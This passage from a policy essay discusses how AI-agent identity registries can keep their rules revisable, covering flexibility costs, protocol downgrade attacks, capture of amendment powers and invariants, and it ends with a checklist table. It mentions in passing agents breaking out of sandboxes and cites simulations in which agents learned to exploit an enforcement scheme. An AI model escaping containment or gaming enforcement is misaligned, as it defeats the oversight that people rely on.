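The legislature would probably exempt agents that are breaking out of a sandbox, because waiting two weeks would be absurd. Fast enforcement close to the hardware suits such emergencies, where almost everybody agrees on the response. It suits late deliveries and disputed refunds much less, because people are more likely to change their minds about the right penalties.

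### What flexibility costs

Collingridge admitted that flexible systems are usually expensive. Croy objects that nobody can measure the expense or the benefit early in a technology's life, which is when Collingridge wanted people to choose. The mistakes that flexibility would make easier to correct might turn out to be too rare or trivial to justify the expense. Croy also thinks an urgent problem can justify a less flexible solution.

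The earlier formula for weighing delay against error gives a limit on what flexibility is worth. If a rule has a probability *p* of being wrong, keeping a wrong rule would cost *L*, and flexibility would reduce the switching cost from *S*₀ to *S*₁, then people should pay no more for flexibility than

*p* × [min(*S*₀, *L*) − min(*S*₁, *L*)].

With the earlier figures, that is 0.4 × (£20 million − £10 million) = £4 million. If keeping the wrong rule would cost only £3 million, the result is zero, because people would put up with the rule under either design.

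Croy is right that these numbers are hard to know, but his own example suggests that experience with similar technology helps. He writes that nobody could foresee the effects of the car in 1908, but people in 1990 could predict those of the electric car much better because they had decades of experience with cars. Agent registries are more like the electric car, because the histories of WHOIS, Aadhaar and the Social Security number already show which parts of an identity system people tend to regret. Designers can therefore spend most of the money on disclosure, new uses and the power to exclude. Croy also recommends that, while people know little, they should try several designs and make sure that at least some are easy to correct.

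### Security holes and moving targets

Flexibility can weaken security. In a downgrade attack, such as POODLE, an attacker tricks two programs into using an older, weaker version of a protocol. Suppose version 1 of an agent ID reveals the principal's name and version 2 hides it. A shop that wants the name could pretend to support only version 1, and an agent programmed to complete the purchase would reveal it.

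If the attacker is an outsider, the agent and the shop can protect themselves by signing the list of versions they offered each other, which reveals any tampering. That doesn't help when the shop is lying. The only reliable protection is a date after which agents refuse to use version 1, even if they lose some sales. A system that nobody can change has its own security problem. Thomson and Pauly point out that engineers must be able to replace cryptographic methods as these become weak.

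A policy service creates another target, because a thief who broke into it could change the rule for every shop at once. Its operators could require each change to be approved by two organisations and published a week before it takes effect. This would be much safer but would also slow down good changes, so the operators would need a faster procedure for emergencies.

Another objection is that sanctions deter people only if they know what will happen to them if they break a rule. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed changing rules too often among the ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. A company won't spend money making its agents comply with a rule that may be gone in a month.

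A rule can be open to change without changing often. A registry could amend its rules on two fixed dates a year, announce the changes in advance and judge each act by the rules in force when it happened, as Blycha and colleagues propose. Agents could also look up the current rule before every purchase, which human shoppers would not do. The methods for catching offenders can change more often than the rules. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents learned to exploit a simple enforcement scheme, so a registry that never changed its methods might soon stop deterring offenders.

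### Who holds the power to amend

The easier a rule is to change, the more a group can gain by controlling the people who can change it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology has become hard to change, partly to groups that form around the technology and have an interest in keeping it. Such groups could also take over a process designed for reform. For example, a group that controlled a policy service able to add a right of appeal within days could remove that right just as quickly.

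Making a registry's uses harder to add than to end would help keep the system changeable. The Social Security number gained new uses far more often than it lost them, so a registry's founding law could let officials end a use by themselves but require a legislative vote to add one. Each new use could also expire after five years. Competing issuers would provide some protection too, unless the same companies controlled them all.

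This works less well when a change helps one group and harms another. A hearing before revocation gives principals more protection and shops less, and each side could describe the change as a new power for the other. An outside body, probably a court, would have to decide which procedure applied. That would take time, and the courts would need to be independent of the government that wanted the change.

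The most fundamental objection is that revisability is itself a value, and some people want certain protections to be beyond the reach of any later majority. Clark and colleagues discuss the cypherpunks, activists who hoped to guarantee privacy through mathematics instead of relying on law or officials. A dissident who relies on an anonymous credential today would not want a system that a future government can easily amend. Clark and colleagues reply that laws and officials are part of society and engineers must accept them. They don't claim to be neutral, and write that "there is no such thing as value-neutral design".

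That reply won't satisfy the dissident, and it shouldn't. Democracies also make some rules deliberately hard to change, including many that protect minorities. Supporters of revisability can accept this if the permanent parts are few and people choose them openly. Thomson and Pauly similarly recommend that protocol designers write down the "invariants", the features that will stay the same, so that everyone knows the rest may change. A registry might promise to reveal the name of anyone who registered under a pseudonym only if a court orders it. A legislature could still offer different terms to people who register later, but those who had relied on the promise would keep its protection.

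### Questions for a proposed agent ID system

| Question | Technique it tests |
|---|---|
| Can lawmakers change a rule without every shop having to update its software? | Separating policy from mechanism |
| Do shops regularly receive values they don't recognise, and does the standard state what they must do with them? | Extension points and GREASE |
| On what date does each old version stop working, and can one side force the other to use it before then? | Version negotiation |
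| Can a principal move to another issuer with the agent's history, and will shops accept the new ID? | Competing issuers |
| How soon does a new rule reach every agent, and does a refusal to renew count as a revocation? | Short-lived credentials |
| What will the registry still know about a purchase after a year, and who else will have a copy? | Data minimisation and deletion |
| Which powers end without a fresh vote, and will legislators have figures on how officials used each one? | Sunset clauses |
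| Can a principal object before losing access, and who pays if the decision was wrong? | Appeal and compensation |
| Which parts are meant to be permanent, and is it harder to add a new use than to end one? | Invariants and unequal rules for amendment |
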